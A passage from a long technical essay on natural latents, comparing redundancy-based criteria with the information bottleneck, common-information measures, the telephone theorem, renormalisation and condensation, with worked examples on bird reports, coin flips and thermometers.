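Chan, Lang and Jenner also asked for more precise statements and complete proofs. Wentworth replied that formalising an idea too early can lead to formalising the wrong thing, and that the priority was to find the right answers rather than defend them. The proofs for hard latents are now complete and short. But the failure of the 2025 lemma supports the critics, because the error was in a step that looked plausible, and no one noticed it until two other people checked line by line.

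Other objections still stand. One is that information theory ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a scrambling function that preserves all the information in the data and is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. Similarly, Bob's latent might determine Alice's even though no feasible calculation could translate one into the other. The translation theorem doesn't address this problem. Wentworth accepted the point completely and said that representation had become the main focus of his work.

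The choice of observations is also disputed. Chan, Lang and Jenner showed that describing the same system with different variables can create or remove redundancy. Wentworth thinks the local structure of physics provides a strongly preferred way to divide a system into variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner doubted this, and the approximate theorems don't resolve the disagreement.

Soares also criticised the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem for merely assuming that a small summary exists, which Wentworth acknowledged as a "great big gap". Natural latents leave much of that gap open. The theorems describe how a natural latent behaves if one exists, and the existence condition specifies what to check, but neither explains why the world should contain so many. Chan, Lang and Jenner made a related criticism of Wentworth's claim that the theory had basically proved that distant parts of the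 world have low-dimensional summaries, and Wentworth conceded that the claim was too strong.

Soares also expected that any notion of naturalness loose enough to include windows would admit a great many abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which of them it used. This is compatible with the uniqueness theorem, which allows at most one natural latent for a given set of observations, up to relabelling and small errors. Two patches of one robin, two robins, and two species of thrush are different sets of observations, and each may have a natural latent at a different level.

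## When the criteria agree and when they differ

The criteria give four different sizes for what the two reports have in common:

| Quantity | What it measures in the two-report example | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gács–Körner common information | the common part, which is the family | 1 |
| Mutual information | how much one report reveals about the other | 1.53 |
| Wyner's common information | the cheapest mediator, a slightly unreliable species label | 1.87 |
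| Entropy of the minimal sufficient statistic | the species in the first report | 2 |

### Why the sizes always come in this order

These quantities keep the same order for any two observations. One way to see why is to imagine a sender with a long list of paired reports, who must send the first report of each pair to one reader and the second to another. The sender transmits one message to both readers and a private message to each. Gray and Wyner analysed this set-up, which *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* describes in detail.

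If the sender gives neither reader more than the 2 bits per report that their own reports require, the largest possible shared message is the common part, as Banerjee and Griffith (2015) explain in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*. The shared message uses 1 bit for the family, and each private message uses 1 bit for the species, for a total of 3 bits per pair of reports. The two reports together have an entropy of only 2.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits are repetition, because the private messages usually agree.

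A sender who instead repeats nothing needs only 2.47 bits per pair. The shared message must then be at least 1.87 bits, which is Wyner's common information. At that minimum, each private message is 0.30 bits, so each reader receives 2.17 bits, 0.17 more than they need.

In general, the repetition under the first rule is I(X1;X2) − K(X1;X2), and the two readers' combined surplus under the second is C(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2). Neither can be negative, so K ≤ I ≤ C. *The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources* (2014) traces the compromises between the two rules. Starting from no repetition, each repeated bit shortens the shared message by more than one bit until only the common part is left. After that, each repeated bit shortens it by exactly one bit.

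The minimal sufficient statistic comes last because it is itself a mediator, and Wyner's measure is the least information a mediator can carry. The statistic's entropy can be much larger than the mutual information. Banerjee and Griffith give a table in which one observation has two values, the other has four, and all eight combinations are almost equally likely. The mutual information is close to zero, but each of the four values implies slightly different probabilities for the two-valued observation, so the statistic must keep all four distinct and needs nearly 2 bits.

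### Where the bottleneck curve leaves the diagonal

The information bottleneck and the common part look like very different ideas, but the common part is visible on the bottleneck's own curve. Let X2 be the relevance variable, and let T be a label, possibly soft, that depends on X2 only through X1. By the chain rule,

I(X1;T) = I(X2;T) + I(X1;T | X2).

T usually contains more information about X1 than about X2. The two amounts are equal exactly when the last term is zero, so that X1 adds nothing about T for someone who already knows X2. In that case, for every pair of values that can occur,

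p(t | x1) = p(t | x1, x2) = p(t | x2).

The first equality holds because T depends on X2 only through X1, and the second because the last term is zero. These matching probabilities make T at best a noisy copy of the common part W, as with the soft labels of Kleinman and colleagues. This result is the double Markov lemma, which Banerjee and Griffith credit to a textbook by Csiszár and Körner.

On a plot of I(X2;T) against I(X1;T), labels that carry equal information about X1 and X2 lie on the diagonal. By the lemma, none of them lies beyond H(W). Every point up to H(W) is attainable, for example with a label that equals W with some probability and is otherwise blank. The bottleneck curve therefore follows the diagonal for exactly K(X1;X2) bits and then drops below it. For the two reports, the curve leaves the diagonal at 1 bit.

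The same argument shows which label a weak bottleneck selects. The objective splits as it did for the two reports, with W in place of the family:

(1 − β) I(W;T) + [I(X1;T | W) − β I(X2;T | W)].

A component has no further common part. Banerjee and Griffith cite a result that, for finite tables, a bit of information about one observation within a component can therefore supply at most a fraction s of a bit about the other, with s less than 1. Here s is the largest such fraction in any component. For β between 1 and 1/s, the bracket is smallest when T contains nothing beyond W, and the first part is smallest when T determines W. The bottleneck therefore selects the common part throughout this range, which runs from 1 to 1.56 in the two-report example.

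A weak bottleneck is also less sensitive to rare errors than the exact common part is. If the second reporter gets the family wrong one time in a million, the exact common part vanishes and the curve leaves the diagonal at the origin. But the curve's initial slope is still almost 1, and at β = 1.3 the best label still records the family almost perfectly. So a β slightly above 1 gives a usable version of the common part for data in which every combination of values can occur.

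### When all the criteria agree

If the common part is also a mediator, it is an exact natural latent. The observations are then independent within each component, so s is zero and the range from 1 to 1/s has no upper limit. The bottleneck therefore selects the natural latent at every β above 1. The natural latent is also the minimal sufficient statistic, because every value of X1 in a component gives the same forecast of X2. All four quantities in the table are equal.

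The converse also holds, since Yu and Tan showed that if either K = I or I = C, the common part is a mediator. The first three quantities are therefore equal exactly when a natural latent exists, and in that case the fourth equals them too.

For example, if each image has only one correct label, the label is a function of the image and is an exact natural latent between the two. Kolchinsky and Tracey show that copying the label is then optimal over the whole range of β, so changing β can't adjust the level of detail. If robins and crows are both labelled "bird", no value of β will make the summary distinguish them.

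Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data*, approach the same condition from machine learning. Their ideal summary T has

I(X1;T) = I(X2;T) = I(X1;X2),

which they call the minimum necessary information. They point out that it is often unattainable and give several conditions that guarantee it or rule it out, but no complete test. For finite tables, the double Markov lemma provides one. A label with the first two amounts equal holds at most H(W) bits, so it can reach I(X1;X2) only if W accounts for all the dependence. The ideal is therefore attainable exactly when there is an exact natural latent.

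One of their examples shows how easily it fails. Three people each toss a fair coin. The first observation records whether at least one of the first two coins landed heads, and the second does the same for the last two. Only the middle coin connects the observations, so it is a mediator. But an observer who sees a "yes" can be only two-thirds confident that the middle coin landed heads. All four combinations of answers can occur, so the common part is empty, although the observations have 0.07 bits of mutual information.

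Wang and colleagues also describe a picture of a cone captioned "tall red cone". The picture gives the exact height, while the caption gives only part of that information, and they count this as another unattainable case. Whether it is one depends on how people use the word "tall". If everyone applied it above one fixed height, "tall" would be an exact natural latent for height, and the number of centimetres would be private to the picture. The difficulty arises when people writing captions use the word inconsistently near the boundary, much as the second reporter confuses siblings.

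For cases where the ideal is unattainable, the method has a parameter that controls how much detail counts as shared. This parameter is the bottleneck's β in another form, and its positive values correspond to β above 1.

Banerjee and Griffith also proposed measuring how far a pair of observations is from full agreement. Their measure is the smallest total error of any soft latent, with the errors added as in Lorell's theorem. They defined it ten years before Wentworth and Lorell's paper and noted that it is much harder to compute than the common part.

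### Weighing the two errors

Most real data have no exact natural latent, so the level depends on how one weighs mediation error against redundancy error. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* simplifies this problem for hard latents. With n observations, and with Σ I(Xi;Λ) as the total information that the latent provides about each of them separately,

- mediation error = D + H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ)
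- sum of the redundancy errors = n H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ)

D is the dependence between the observations without conditioning on the latent. Among latents with the same entropy, the one with the most total information therefore minimizes both errors, so there is a trade-off only in choosing the entropy.

The post doesn't combine the two lines into one objective, but the algebra is short. If a bit of mediation error counts w times as much as a bit of redundancy error, the weighted total is

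w D + (w + n) H(Λ) − (w + 1) Σ I(Xi;Λ).

The first term is fixed. Dividing the rest by w + n shows that the best hard latent is the one that minimises

H(Λ) − [(w + 1)/(w + n)] Σ I(Xi;Λ).

This is a deterministic information bottleneck in which every observation is a relevance variable, so searching for an approximate natural latent is also a bottleneck problem.

The connection is even closer when there are two observations and the latent is a function of the first. The latent's information about X1 is then its whole entropy, and minimising the weighted total amounts to minimising

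H(Λ) − (w + 1) I(X2;Λ).

So β = w + 1. As w approaches zero, only redundancy matters and the best latent is the common part. As w grows without limit, only mediation matters and the best latent is the minimal sufficient statistic.

The total error in Lorell's theorem uses w = 1. With that weight, the family has a total error of 1 − h(q) and the species has h(q), where q is the second reporter's error rate. The two are equal when h(q) = 0.5, at q ≈ 0.11. At the usual 10%, the species has the lower total error, 0.47 bits compared with 0.53 for the family. At 12%, the family's is lower by about the same margin.

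The switch happens because, with w = 1, a one-bit distinction is worth adding if the n observations supply more than (n + 1)/2 bits about it in total. For two observations the threshold is 1.5 bits. The first report supplies 1 bit about the distinction between siblings and the second supplies 0.53, so the total of 1.53 bits is just above the threshold.

*Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* describes the range of entropies over which reducing either the mediation error or the redundancy error increases the other. The range runs from the entropy of the finest redundant latent to that of the smallest mediator. In the two-report example, it runs from 1 bit (the family) to 2 bits (the species). Below this range, going from "animal" to the family reduces the mediation error without increasing the redundancy error. Above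 it, adding an unrelated coin toss to the species increases the redundancy error without reducing the mediation error. Within it, a label that distinguishes robins from song thrushes but not crows from jays has 1.5 bits of entropy, with about 0.27 bits of mediation error and 0.23 bits of redundancy error. When an exact natural latent exists, the range shrinks to a single point.

### Three kinds of disagreement

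All these links assume that the relevance variable is one of the observations. When it is something else, the bottleneck and the redundancy criteria can select completely different information.

**A relevant fact in only one observation.** Suppose the first report also records whether the animal is injured, which is true half the time regardless of species. A vet would choose injury as the relevance variable, and the bottleneck, given both reports, would then keep 1 bit for the injury and discard the species and family. Under the redundancy criteria, the best latent omits the injury for any weight w. Adding it to the family label raises the redundancy error by 1 bit, because the second report doesn't mention it, and leaves the mediation error unchanged.

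In practice, one observation can contain useful information that the other lacks. Wang and colleagues give the example of judging someone's feelings from a video, where the words may state an opinion while the tone of voice and the face add something the words leave out. Their other example pairs the molecular structure of a cancer drug with measurements of treated cells. The measurements show the detailed state of the healthy cells, while the structure shows only that the drug does not affect them. Both examples violate an assumption that CLIP and other large models trained on paired images and text rely on, which is that later tasks will need exactly the information that the image and text share.

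**A shared but irrelevant fact.** Suppose both reports are images from the same website, one of eight equally common websites that each stamp their own watermark on every image. The common part grows from 1 bit to 4 bits, 3 of which identify the website. If the relevance variable is the animal's species, the bottleneck discards the watermark at every β. If the relevance variable is the second image, the bottleneck starts to keep the watermark and the family at β = 1, but the species only at β = 1.56, so the redundancy criterion rates the watermark as a better concept than "robin".

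In a more realistic example from the tutorial, sensors track a speaker's tongue and jaw while a microphone records the sound. The two recordings share the sounds of the words, but also the speaker's identity, age and speaking rate. Redundancy removes the echo of the room, because only the microphone picks it up, but it can't remove the speaker's identity, which is irrelevant to a transcript. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* lists separating a factor of interest from other shared factors as an open problem.

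Suppose that in one species of thrush the males have long bills and the females short ones, while in a second species the reverse is true. Two species of crow differ in the same way. One observer records a bird's family and sex, and another records its family and bill length. If all combinations of family, sex and bill length are equally likely, neither observer can tell the two species in a family apart, but together they can identify the species with certainty. The species within a family is the exclusive-or of sex and bill length, meaning that it depends only on whether the two match, where male matches long and female matches short.

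With the species as the relevance variable, the bottleneck applied to both observations keeps 2 bits. The redundancy criteria select the family, which is an exact natural latent here because sex and bill length are independent within each family. The species is not a mediator, because once it is known, the sex determines the bill length. Conditioning on the species therefore creates one bit of dependence between them.

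Banerjee and Griffith use an example with the same probabilities to criticise a popular measure of redundancy. The measure takes the information that one observation provides about Y and subtracts what it provides when the other observation is already known. In the thrush example, the sex observer provides 1 bit about the species in both cases, so the difference is zero. Yet one bit about the species is available from either observer alone, and the subtraction cancels it against another bit that is available only from the two together.

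Williams and Beer proposed dividing what two observations reveal about Y into a part that either provides, a part unique to each, and a part that requires both. Banerjee and Griffith show that the common part is not enough to define this division. Let Y be the two original reports together, with 2.47 bits of entropy. The common part gives 1 bit that either report provides, which leaves 1 bit unique to each. These add up to 3 bits, so the part that requires both reports would have to be −0.53 bits, and a negative amount of information makes no sense here. The excess of 0.53 bits is the family's mediation error.

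### Choosing a purpose or choosing a division

Both criteria require two choices. The bottleneck requires Y and β, and redundancy requires a division of the data into observations and a tolerance for error. So the usual objection to the bottleneck, that its choices reflect someone's purpose and not the world, can also be raised against redundancy.

The exact definition of a natural latent needs no tolerance, but *approximate natural latents have exact prices* calls the latents that meet it "measure-zero objects". Once errors are allowed, someone has to choose how to weigh them, and for two observations that weight is β − 1, so neither approach has an advantage on this point.

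How much the weight matters depends on the data. In the two-report example, the species overtakes the family when w exceeds h(q)/(1 − h(q)). If the second reporter confuses siblings 1% of the time, any weight above 0.09 selects the species. With an error rate of 40%, any weight below 33 selects the family. Two people with different priorities would agree in either case, because one of the latents is close to natural. At an error rate of 10%, the threshold is 0.88, and a small difference in priorities can change the level. Reporting the range of weights over which a level is best is therefore more informative than defending a single weight.

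The choice between a relevance variable and a division is harder to settle, partly because a division can select the same information as a relevance variable. One can remove the watermark by pairing images from different websites, and keep the injury by adding it to the second report. One can keep the species of the imaginary thrushes by treating the two observers as a single observation and comparing it with another sighting of the same bird. Each change makes the redundancy criterion select the desired information, but choosing the change requires already knowing what is relevant.

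Even so, people can often agree on a division more easily than on a purpose. Two people with different aims can both accept that a photograph has a left half and a right half, or that Monday's observations are separate from Tuesday's. This gives the redundancy criterion an advantage when the goal is to find concepts that another person or machine, whose aims are unknown, is likely to have. For a known task, the bottleneck is safer because the relevant fact may appear in only one observation. For example, a mushroom's smell may help determine whether it is poisonous, but the redundancy criterion could discard the smell because it doesn't appear in the photograph.

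## How the division into observations sets the level

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and the two biases are equally likely. One flip reduces the uncertainty about the bias only from 1 bit to 0.97 bits, so the bias is far from redundant if each flip counts as an observation. After 500 flips the uncertainty is below 0.0001 bits, so the bias is almost perfectly redundant if each observation is a batch of 500 flips. The coin is the same in both cases. Unlike the bottleneck, redundancy criteria therefore let us adjust the level of abstraction by choosing what counts as one observation and how many observations a reader needs.

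### The size of an observation

Those figures come from an upper limit on the uncertainty after n flips. The derivation starts from the inequality

h(p) ≤ 2√(p(1 − p)),

whose two sides are equal when p is 0, ½ or 1. For a particular sequence x of n flips, let p be the probability that the bias is 0.6. By Bayes' rule, P(x) · p is half of P(x | 0.6), and P(x) · (1 − p) is half of P(x | 0.4). Hence

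P(x) · h(p) ≤ √(P(x | 0.6) · P(x | 0.4)).

Summing the left side over all sequences gives the average uncertainty about the bias. Because the flips are independent given the bias, the sum of the right side is a product of n equal factors, one per flip. Each factor is √(0.6 × 0.4) for heads plus √(0.4 × 0.6) for tails. Therefore

H(bias | n flips) ≤ (2√0.24)^n ≈ 0.98^n.

For 100 flips the limit is 0.13 bits (the exact uncertainty is about 0.08), and for 500 flips it is about 0.00004 bits.

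Any two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias has no mediation error at any batch size. But it is never an exact natural latent, because any two batch outcomes can occur together, and under Wentworth and Lorell's existence condition no exact natural latent exists in that case.

For single flips, a constant label is a much better latent than the bias. Two flips have only 0.001 bits of mutual information, so ignoring the bias adds almost no error, while the bias has redundancy errors that add up to 1.94 bits. The two latents have about the same total error when each batch contains 50 flips, and the bias is better with larger batches.

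Larger batches also make finer distinctions redundant. To get the same limit of 0.13 bits for biases of 0.60 and 0.61, each batch needs about 39,000 flips instead of 100. Halving the gap between two biases roughly quadruples the number of flips needed. So if the bias can take any value, the batch size determines how many of its decimal places are redundant.

Photographs work in much the same way. A small patch of a photograph, showing some feathers, may reveal only that the animal is a bird, while the whole photograph shows that it is a robin. "Robin" therefore has a large redundancy error when the observations are patches and almost none when they are whole photographs.

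### How many observations must suffice

Another way to set the level, without merging observations into batches, is to change how many observations are needed to recover the latent. Strong redundancy requires that any one observation be enough, while weak redundancy requires only that any n − 1 of the n observations be enough. Intermediate conditions require that any k of them be enough, for some k between 1 and n − 1.

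When each of 1,000 coin flips is a separate observation, the coin's bias fails strong redundancy badly, but any 999 flips leave at most about a billionth of a bit of uncertainty about it. A continuous example shows the range between the two conditions. Suppose 24 thermometers measure a temperature that varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a degree. After one reading, the other 23 add 2.14 bits of information about the temperature. After 6 readings the rest add 0.98 bits, after 12 they add 0.49 bits, and after 23 the last adds 0.03 bits.

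The choice of k can move the latent from one level to another. Imagine a thousand photographs of birds, of which 100 show robins and two show the same injured robin. If each photograph reveals the relevant facts about whatever it shows, then

- one photograph is enough to learn a fact about birds in general,
- any 901 are enough to learn a fact about robins, because at least one of them must show a robin,
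- any 999 are enough to learn a fact about the injured robin.

Strong redundancy therefore keeps only facts about birds in general, whereas weak redundancy also keeps details that only two photographs share.

Researchers often convert weak redundancy into strong redundancy by grouping the observations into two or three batches, because the strong condition leads to tighter theorems. However, the grouping affects the result. If someone splits the photographs in half at random, facts about robins will almost certainly be in both halves, but facts about the injured robin will be in both only half the time.

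### What remains predictable far away

In a physical system, the observations may be regions of space, and distance then has an effect similar to k. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* uses the analogy of the game of telephone, in which people pass a whispered message down a line. The variables are layers M0, M1, M2 and so on, such as successive shells of metal around a small patch of a gear. Each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it.

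The information that a layer provides about M0 can't increase with distance, and it can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. The loss at each link,

I(M0;Mn) − I(M0;Mn+1) = I(M0;Mn | Mn+1),

must therefore shrink towards zero. If a loss is exactly zero, the two layers give the same forecast of M0. This forecast is a label that either layer determines alone, so it is a redundant latent. At unlimited distance, the only information that survives is information that each layer passes on perfectly.

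A chain of reporters illustrates this. Each reporter repeats the previous report with the second reporter's two faults from earlier, naming the sibling species one time in ten and a species of the other family one time in a million. The information about the original animal falls as follows, in bits:

| Links in the chain | About the family | About the species within the family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
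| 10 | 1.00 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the comment *Uncharitable Summary*, a reader objects that the theorem's mathematics is close to a tautology, since it says only that one cannot go on losing information for ever. This fairly describes the first step of the proof, but the connection with redundancy is less obvious and more useful. However, the theorem gives no rate of loss, and in this chain no information survives in the limit. The family stands out because the two error rates are so different that it is the right answer over a wide range of distances, from about ten links to ten thousand. If the error rates were similar, the family would not be so clearly the right answer at any distance.

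### Redrawing the observations

The Telephone Theorem requires a choice of layers, and different layers might lead to different summaries. Wentworth's later post *Abstractions as Redundant Information* defines redundant information without a choice of layers. One starts with a value for every variable, then repeatedly picks a variable at random and replaces its value with one drawn from its distribution given the current values of all the others. The redundant information is the information about the starting values that remains after many replacements.

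If a coin flip has a perfect written record, redrawing either one given the other restores its value. If the record is wrong one time in ten, repeated redraws gradually erase the original result. The same happens to the two reports about an animal. Redrawing them alternately never changes the family, but each redraw multiplies the correlation with the original sibling by 0.8, just as each link of the chain does, so eventually only the family, which is the common part, remains.

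If every combination of values is possible, repeated redraws eventually erase all information about a finite system's starting values. In a large system, much of that information can survive any practical number of redraws. Wentworth gives the example of many noisy measurements of a stick's length. If 10,000 measurements each have an error of about 1 cm, redrawing the length and then all the measurements moves their average by roughly 0.014 cm. A hundred rounds move it by about 0.14 cm, and a million rounds by about 14 cm. Whether the length counts as redundant therefore depends on the number of redraws compared with the number of measurements. Wentworth avoids this problem by considering infinitely many variables, but for a finite system someone has to choose the number of redraws, which is another tolerance.

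The main result is that, in systems where each variable interacts directly with only a few neighbours, variables that are far apart are independent given the information that survives redrawing. This holds whichever nested layers one uses to define "far apart". In a gear, for example, the rotation speed survives because it can still be measured from any other patch of metal after one patch is redrawn. Once the speed is known, the rattling of atoms in one patch gives no information about the rattling far away. Wentworth says the proofs have the rigour usual in physics and expects them to contain subtle errors in how they treat infinite limits.

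A later version of the construction redraws each variable only once, given the original values of the others. The list of new values is a latent, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the natural latent in advance. For the 24 thermometers, this list is about as good a latent as the temperature. Its mediation error is 0.001 bits, compared with zero for the temperature, and its redundancy error is 2.13 bits, compared with 2.14.

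### Renormalisation

Physicists already had a method for finding what matters at large scales, called renormalisation, in which they repeatedly replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one. For a magnet made of tiny spins that point up or down, for instance, they might replace each block of spins with a single spin that points the way most of them do. After enough repetitions, many details of the original description fade, while a few variables continue to affect the system's behaviour.

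Most versions of the renormalization group require deciding in advance how to order the details, such as from short wavelengths to long ones. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) contrasts this with the information bottleneck, where the relevance variable determines the order. If that variable is a distant region of the same system, the bottleneck keeps the details that carry information about that region.

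The formula for Gaussian variables shows why this picks out large-scale features. Suppose a region has two independent features, and the correlation of each with its counterpart elsewhere is multiplied by a constant for each step of distance, 0.9 for one feature and 0.5 for the other. A feature enters the summary when β exceeds the inverse square of that correlation. One step away, the thresholds are 1.23 and 4. Ten steps away, they are 8.2 and just over a million, so a bottleneck that predicts a region at that distance keeps only the longer-range feature for any β between those values.

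*Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon and colleagues, 2020) formally connects the two notions of relevance. When the relevance variable is a distant region, the bottleneck first keeps the large-scale variables that physicists call relevant. Instead of choosing β, one can fix the size of the summary. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018) describes a method that compresses a block of spins into a summary of a set type and size, such as one new spin.

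With either method, someone still has to set the scale by choosing the size of a block and the distance to the other region. The choice matters little if there is a large gap between short-range and long-range features. A magnet near its critical temperature has no such gap. It contains large regions of aligned spins, with smaller islands of the same shapes inside them at every scale, so a single latent would have to leave out structure at most of those scales.

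### A latent for every subset

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) doesn't require a single level. It assigns a separate latent to each subset of the observations, although many of them may be empty. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the idea with an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is labelled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, so material that several answers need should be in a shared notebook, but not in one that clerks must fetch for unrelated questions.

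In mathematical terms, Λ_S is the latent for a subset S of the observations. The latents whose subsets include an observation must together determine it. For a query about a set A of observations, the conditioned score is

score(A) = Σ H(Λ_S | the latents of all larger subsets containing S),

summed over every S that has at least one member in common with A. The conditioning reflects the fact that a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook also fetches the more general ones, so the specialised one need not repeat them.

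The score is at least H(X_A), the entropy of the observations in the query, because the latents it includes are enough to reconstruct those observations. A condensation is perfect if the score equals H(X_A) for every query.

In *Elementary Condensation*, Kirchner (2026) gives an example in which a fair coin selects a topic, animals or tools, and each of three positions in a text then contains one of two words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The text has 4 bits of entropy, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so answering a query about the first two words requires reading 4 bits. Their entropy is only 3 bits, because they share the topic. If the topic has its own latent covering all three positions, every query requires reading exactly as many bits as the entropy of the words involved. If that latent covers only the second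 and third positions, the first word has to store the topic again, and a query about the first two words again requires reading 4 bits. A latent therefore has to contain the right information and also cover the right observations.

In the two-report example, the shared latent and the two private ones correspond to the Gray–Wyner sender's messages. If the shared latent is the family, a query about both reports takes 0.53 bits too many, which is the mediation error. If it is the species in the first report, a query about the second report alone takes 0.47 bits too many, which is the redundancy error. With two observations, a perfect condensation exists exactly when an exact natural latent does.

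Condensation differs more from natural latents when there are several levels. Suppose four photographs from the same region, two of robins and two of song thrushes, show independent one-bit facts. All four show whether thrushes in the region have moulted. Both robin photographs show whether robins are breeding, and both song thrush photographs show whether song thrushes are breeding. Each photograph also has one private bit, such as whether the sky is clear.

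No natural latent exists for all four photographs. The finest redundant latent is the moulting fact, but it leaves 2 bits of dependence, one between the two robins and one between the two song thrushes. A condensation can assign the moulting fact to the set of all four photographs, each breeding fact to its own pair, and the private bits to the individual photographs. Every query then requires exactly as many bits as its entropy, so this condensation is perfect even though it contains three levels.

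### Perfect condensations and agreement

A condensation is perfect exactly when it satisfies two conditions:

- Every observation in a subset S determines Λ_S on its own.
- Each latent is independent of the latents outside its own subset's smaller subsets, given the latents of all larger subsets that contain it.

Under the second condition, latents may depend on one another only through more general ones. In the example, facts about robins and song thrushes could be related through a fact about thrushes, but not directly.

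Two people who each find a perfect condensation of the same observations must largely agree. For any subset S of the observations, each person's latents at S and above (those whose subsets contain all of S) determine the other's. For a pair of observations, this follows from the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent. One person's latents at the pair and above are a mediator, since the two observations are independent given them, and the other person's are redundant, since either observation alone determines them.

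This extends to a third observation. Two collections of the first person's latents each determine the second person's latents for the triple and above: those at the original pair and above, and those that involve the third observation. These collections are independent given the latents they share, which are those at the triple and above, so the shared latents must determine the second person's latents by themselves. Repeating the argument covers subsets of any size.

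The agreement is cumulative, so two people's individual latents can differ. For the robin photographs, one person might store whether robins are breeding, and another might store whether their breeding status matches the moulting fact. Anyone who also knows the moulting fact can translate between these two bits. When the scores are only nearly perfect, information may leak into neighbouring latents, and under the approximate theorem, recovering one person's concept may require a slightly larger collection of the other's latents.

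Researchers worked out in 2026 how to convert natural latents into condensations and back. To turn a natural latent Λ into a condensation, assign Λ to the subset of all the observations, assign each observation to itself, and leave every other latent empty. For a query A, the score exceeds its minimum by

[Σ H(X_i | Λ) − H(X_A | Λ)] + H(Λ | X_A),

where the sum covers the observations in A. The expression in brackets is at most the mediation error, and the last term is at most the redundancy error. If both errors are at most ε, the condensation is therefore within 2ε of perfect for every query. The agreement theorem then also yields the uniqueness of exact natural latents as a special case.

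Conversely, a condensation provides a latent for any group of observations. All the latents that involve at least two members of the group together form a mediator that satisfies weak redundancy. For the four photographs, this collection consists of the moulting fact and both breeding facts, and any three photographs determine it. If the group has no further structure among its smaller subsets, the latents that cover the whole group also satisfy strong redundancy. For the two robin photographs, this natural latent consists of the moulting fact and the robins' breeding status, while for a photograph of a robin and one of a song thrush it is only the moulting fact. A single condensation can therefore contain natural latents at different levels for different groups.

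### When levels overlap

A larger example from the 2026 work has 36 points in a plane, arranged in four clusters that form two groups. The clusters have similar shapes, and those in the same group have centres close together. A condensation can store the common shape at the top, then the location of each group, the centre of each cluster, and the details of each point. This scores well on most queries. A model that encodes all 36 points in one vector performs well when the query covers all of them, but a query about one point still requires the whole vector. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones has a similar problem with most small queries.

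The scores in the cluster example are not perfect, because a single point gives only an approximate location for the centre of its cluster. Some other data have no nearly perfect condensation. One example is the imaginary thrushes whose sex and bill length together identify the species, when the sex, the bill length and the species within the family are three separate observations. Any two of these are independent, but together those two determine the third. If all three are stored separately, a query about all of them requires 3 bits, although their joint entropy is 2 bits. Storing only the sex and the bill length, and working out the species from them, removes the repetition, but then a query about the species alone requires 2 bits instead of 1.

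Eisenstat has since studied a looser condition, in which any sufficiently large part of a latent's subset must determine the latent. This brings back the choice of k. For two people's latents to match one to one, the levels must also be well separated. In an image of a tree, for example, one latent might describe the tree's rough shape and another a branch. To show that the shape is a separate concept, one must be able to recover it from pixels that don't show the branch. This is easy if the branch is a small part of the tree but difficult if it is a large one.

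A random walk, where each position differs from the last by one step up or down, has no such separation. One person might summarise it by its position at the midpoint, then at the quarter points, and so on, while another divides it at slightly different times. Both summaries are reasonable, but their latents do not match one to one. However, a few latents in one summary nearly determine each latent in the other, as they do for any two condensations that meet the looser condition. This agreement is weaker than sharing a concept, but it may be enough for translation.

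The size of an observation matters again in a version of condensation that uses strings of text or computer code instead of random variables. In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Jeremy Gillen gives the example of a long string of random bits, 70% of them ones. Ideally, a top-level string would record the 70%, and each bit would have its own string, with an average information content of 0.88 bits. But a non-empty string can't be shorter than one bit, so one can either leave out the 70% or encode the observations in groups. Encoding them in pairs takes an average of 1.81 bits per pair, or 0.905 bits per observation, but answering a query about one observation then requires the string for both. The proposed solution is to have the top-level string assign probabilities to the others, so that a likely string counts as less than one bit.

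### Whether the division can be justified

Eisenstat calls the X variables "given variables" rather than observations. Demski explains that dividing up what one observes is "already putting a conceptual frame" on it, and prefers to treat the variables as questions of interest. This makes the choice of variables explicit, but it also makes condensation more like the bottleneck, since both then start from what someone wants to know. Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and hopes for a theory of agreement between minds instead of a single correct description. But once the given variables are fixed, the current mathematics can single out one set of concepts, up to translation.

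Kirchner divides text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes, but says that the theory doesn't require this. This choice affected the results. In the openings of children's stories, where phrases like "once upon a time" occupy the same positions, features from a language model saved bits compared with storing each token separately. In random 12-token passages from the web, they saved almost nothing. Kirchner concludes only that shared concepts in ordinary text are not tied to fixed positions, not that the text lacks them, and suggests dividing it into grammatical units instead.

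The redrawing theorem gives some support to Wentworth's view that the local structure of physics favours one division, because the same information mediates between distant variables for any choice of nested layers. Someone who draws the patch boundaries on a gear slightly differently should still find the rotation speed. But the theorem assumes the variables and their local connections, so it can't justify them.

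Even two divisions that respect time and place can lead to different levels. Suppose that each morning for ten days, a machine chooses a new coin with a bias of 0.4 or 0.6 and flips it 1,000 times that day. If one observation contains the odd-numbered flips and the other the even-numbered ones, each has 500 flips from every day, and the ten daily biases are very nearly a natural latent with 10 bits of entropy. If each day is an observation, the observations are independent, and the natural latent is a constant.

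Both divisions are sensible. The first is useful for finding what carries over to more flips on the same day, and the second for finding what carries over to another day. With animals, the similar choice is whether a second observation should show the same robin, another robin or another kind of bird. Knowing the probabilities does not settle which division to use, but it lets us check how many divisions lead to the same latent. A concept that survives many divisions, such as the gear's rotation speed, depends less on anyone's choice than one that appears under only a single division.

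## Learning what two views share

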